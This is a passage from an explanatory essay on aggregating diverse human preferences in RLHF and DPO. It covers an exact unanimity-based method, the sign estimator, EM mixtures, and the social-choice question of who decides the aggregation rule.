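$$\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap. The second term accounts for the way that disagreement pulls the pooled rate towards one half. Adding it to DPO's likelihood moved the policy closer to the optimum in a small simulation, but it is still an approximation.

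An exact method needs one choice from every type on every pair of responses, and uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. For $K$ equally common types,

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y_1)}{P(\text{all choose } y_2)}=\prod_k\frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)}=\exp\Big(\sum_k\Delta_k\Big),$$

so the log-odds among unanimous choices equal $K$ times the average gap. If one type chooses A with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, both choose A 18% of the time and both choose B 8% of the time. The log-odds are 0.81, and half of that is the correct average gap of 0.41. A pooled fit would give 0.20. The price is that 74% of the data go unused, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this kind must discard the disagreements. With ten types that are nearly indifferent, only about 0.2% of pairs would be unanimous.

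They tested the exact method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. But to build the training data, they resampled the three types' choices on each pair until all three agreed. The comparison doesn't account for the extra labels this required, and real annotators could hardly keep answering the same question until they agreed.

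As a more practical alternative, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a reward for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the data for DPO. This method uses every comparison but requires a reward for each type. EM can estimate these rewards, though Shirali and colleagues object that it adds complexity and has no guarantees.

### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, also aim for the average reward, but they use anonymous comparisons and assume instead that people's rewards are distributed symmetrically around the average. Anyone who likes a response more than average then has a counterpart who likes it less than average by the same amount. If two responses have the same average reward, symmetry means that each wins exactly half of the pooled comparisons. A response's win rate rises with its lead in average reward, so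 on every pair the response with the higher average wins more than half of the comparisons.

The size of the majority is still distorted, but its direction is right. The estimator therefore selects the reward function that ranks the fewest comparisons wrongly, instead of the one that best matches the preference rates. The penalty for ranking a pair wrongly is largest when the vote on it is lopsided and almost zero when the vote is nearly even. Aouad and colleagues show that with normally distributed features, the usual fit weights each person by the average variance of their choices. People with strong preferences choose consistently, so they have less influence than people who are nearly indifferent.

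Gradient descent can't minimise a count of errors, because small changes to the reward usually leave the count unchanged. Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. With a linear reward, the method recovers the direction of the average preference vector but not its length, so the developer still has to choose how strongly the policy should follow the reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the proven error bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

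Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for tastes that follow a bell curve, but a poor one for hidden types, because a population with two types is symmetric only if they are equally common. In an example that Aouad and colleagues use against the pooled fit, 70% of people slightly prefer one option, with a gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the minority's gap is −4, the average gap is −0.5, but the first option wins 51.7% of comparisons. The sign estimator would make the same mistake as the pooled fit and rank the first option higher.

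The sign estimator still did better than the pooled fit in their experiment, which doesn't satisfy the assumption exactly either. GPT-4o-mini simulated 200 people, based on their answers to a long survey, and gave each simulated person's preferences between chatbot responses. The angle between the estimated and true average preference vectors fell from 63 degrees with the pooled fit to 41 degrees with the sign estimator. Disagreement with the choices implied by the true average fell from about 12% to 8%.

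The sign estimator also beat the EM algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF. EM with two types improved on the pooled fit, but it did worse with three or five. Aouad and colleagues suggest that splitting the data made the estimates noisier, or that EM reached poor stationary points. The conditions were also difficult for this algorithm, which used hard assignment with only five comparisons per person and a reward with 2,880 features. Soft assignment with dozens of comparisons per person might have done better. A summary of the ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* reports that the estimator also predicted preferences more accurately than several methods that model user groups, in tests that included real human feedback.

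The sign estimator sometimes estimates the average better than a mixture does, but it doesn't provide separate rewards for each type, so a developer can't use it to find the worst-off type, calculate regrets or personalise answers.

### Who should choose the rule?

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, suggests an objection to all these methods. A developer who picks an objective decides whose preferences take priority, and better estimation can't justify that decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that many machine-learning systems already make such decisions, often "implicitly and without explicit normative scrutiny", because their loss functions work as aggregation rules.

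This applies equally to ordinary RLHF. A developer who fits one reward to everyone has in effect chosen the Borda count, usually without intending to. Keeping the standard method is therefore not neutral. With an explicit objective, critics at least have something definite to dispute.

Some researchers reply by arguing for a particular rule. Aouad and colleagues justify the average with Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from axioms about rational choice under risk. But the theorem doesn't specify how to compare one person's units of utility with another's, so the problem of scale remains. The result of Shirali and colleagues also favours the average, by showing which rules comparisons alone can support. A defender of max-min can accept that result and use other evidence of how well off each group is, such as surveys of satisfaction with the current model.

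Shirali and colleagues concede that the choice is "inherently a social and policy question rather than purely a technical one". They add that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight, and they doubt that people have reward functions at all in some settings. They also warn against treating a trained policy as a statement of what the population wants, even when the estimate of the average is sound.

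A developer can make the decision easier to examine by training a policy under each objective and publishing the results for each type. If the policies hardly differ, the choice of rule matters little for that product. If they differ as much as A, B and C do in the example, the people affected can see what they would lose under each rule before the developer commits to one.
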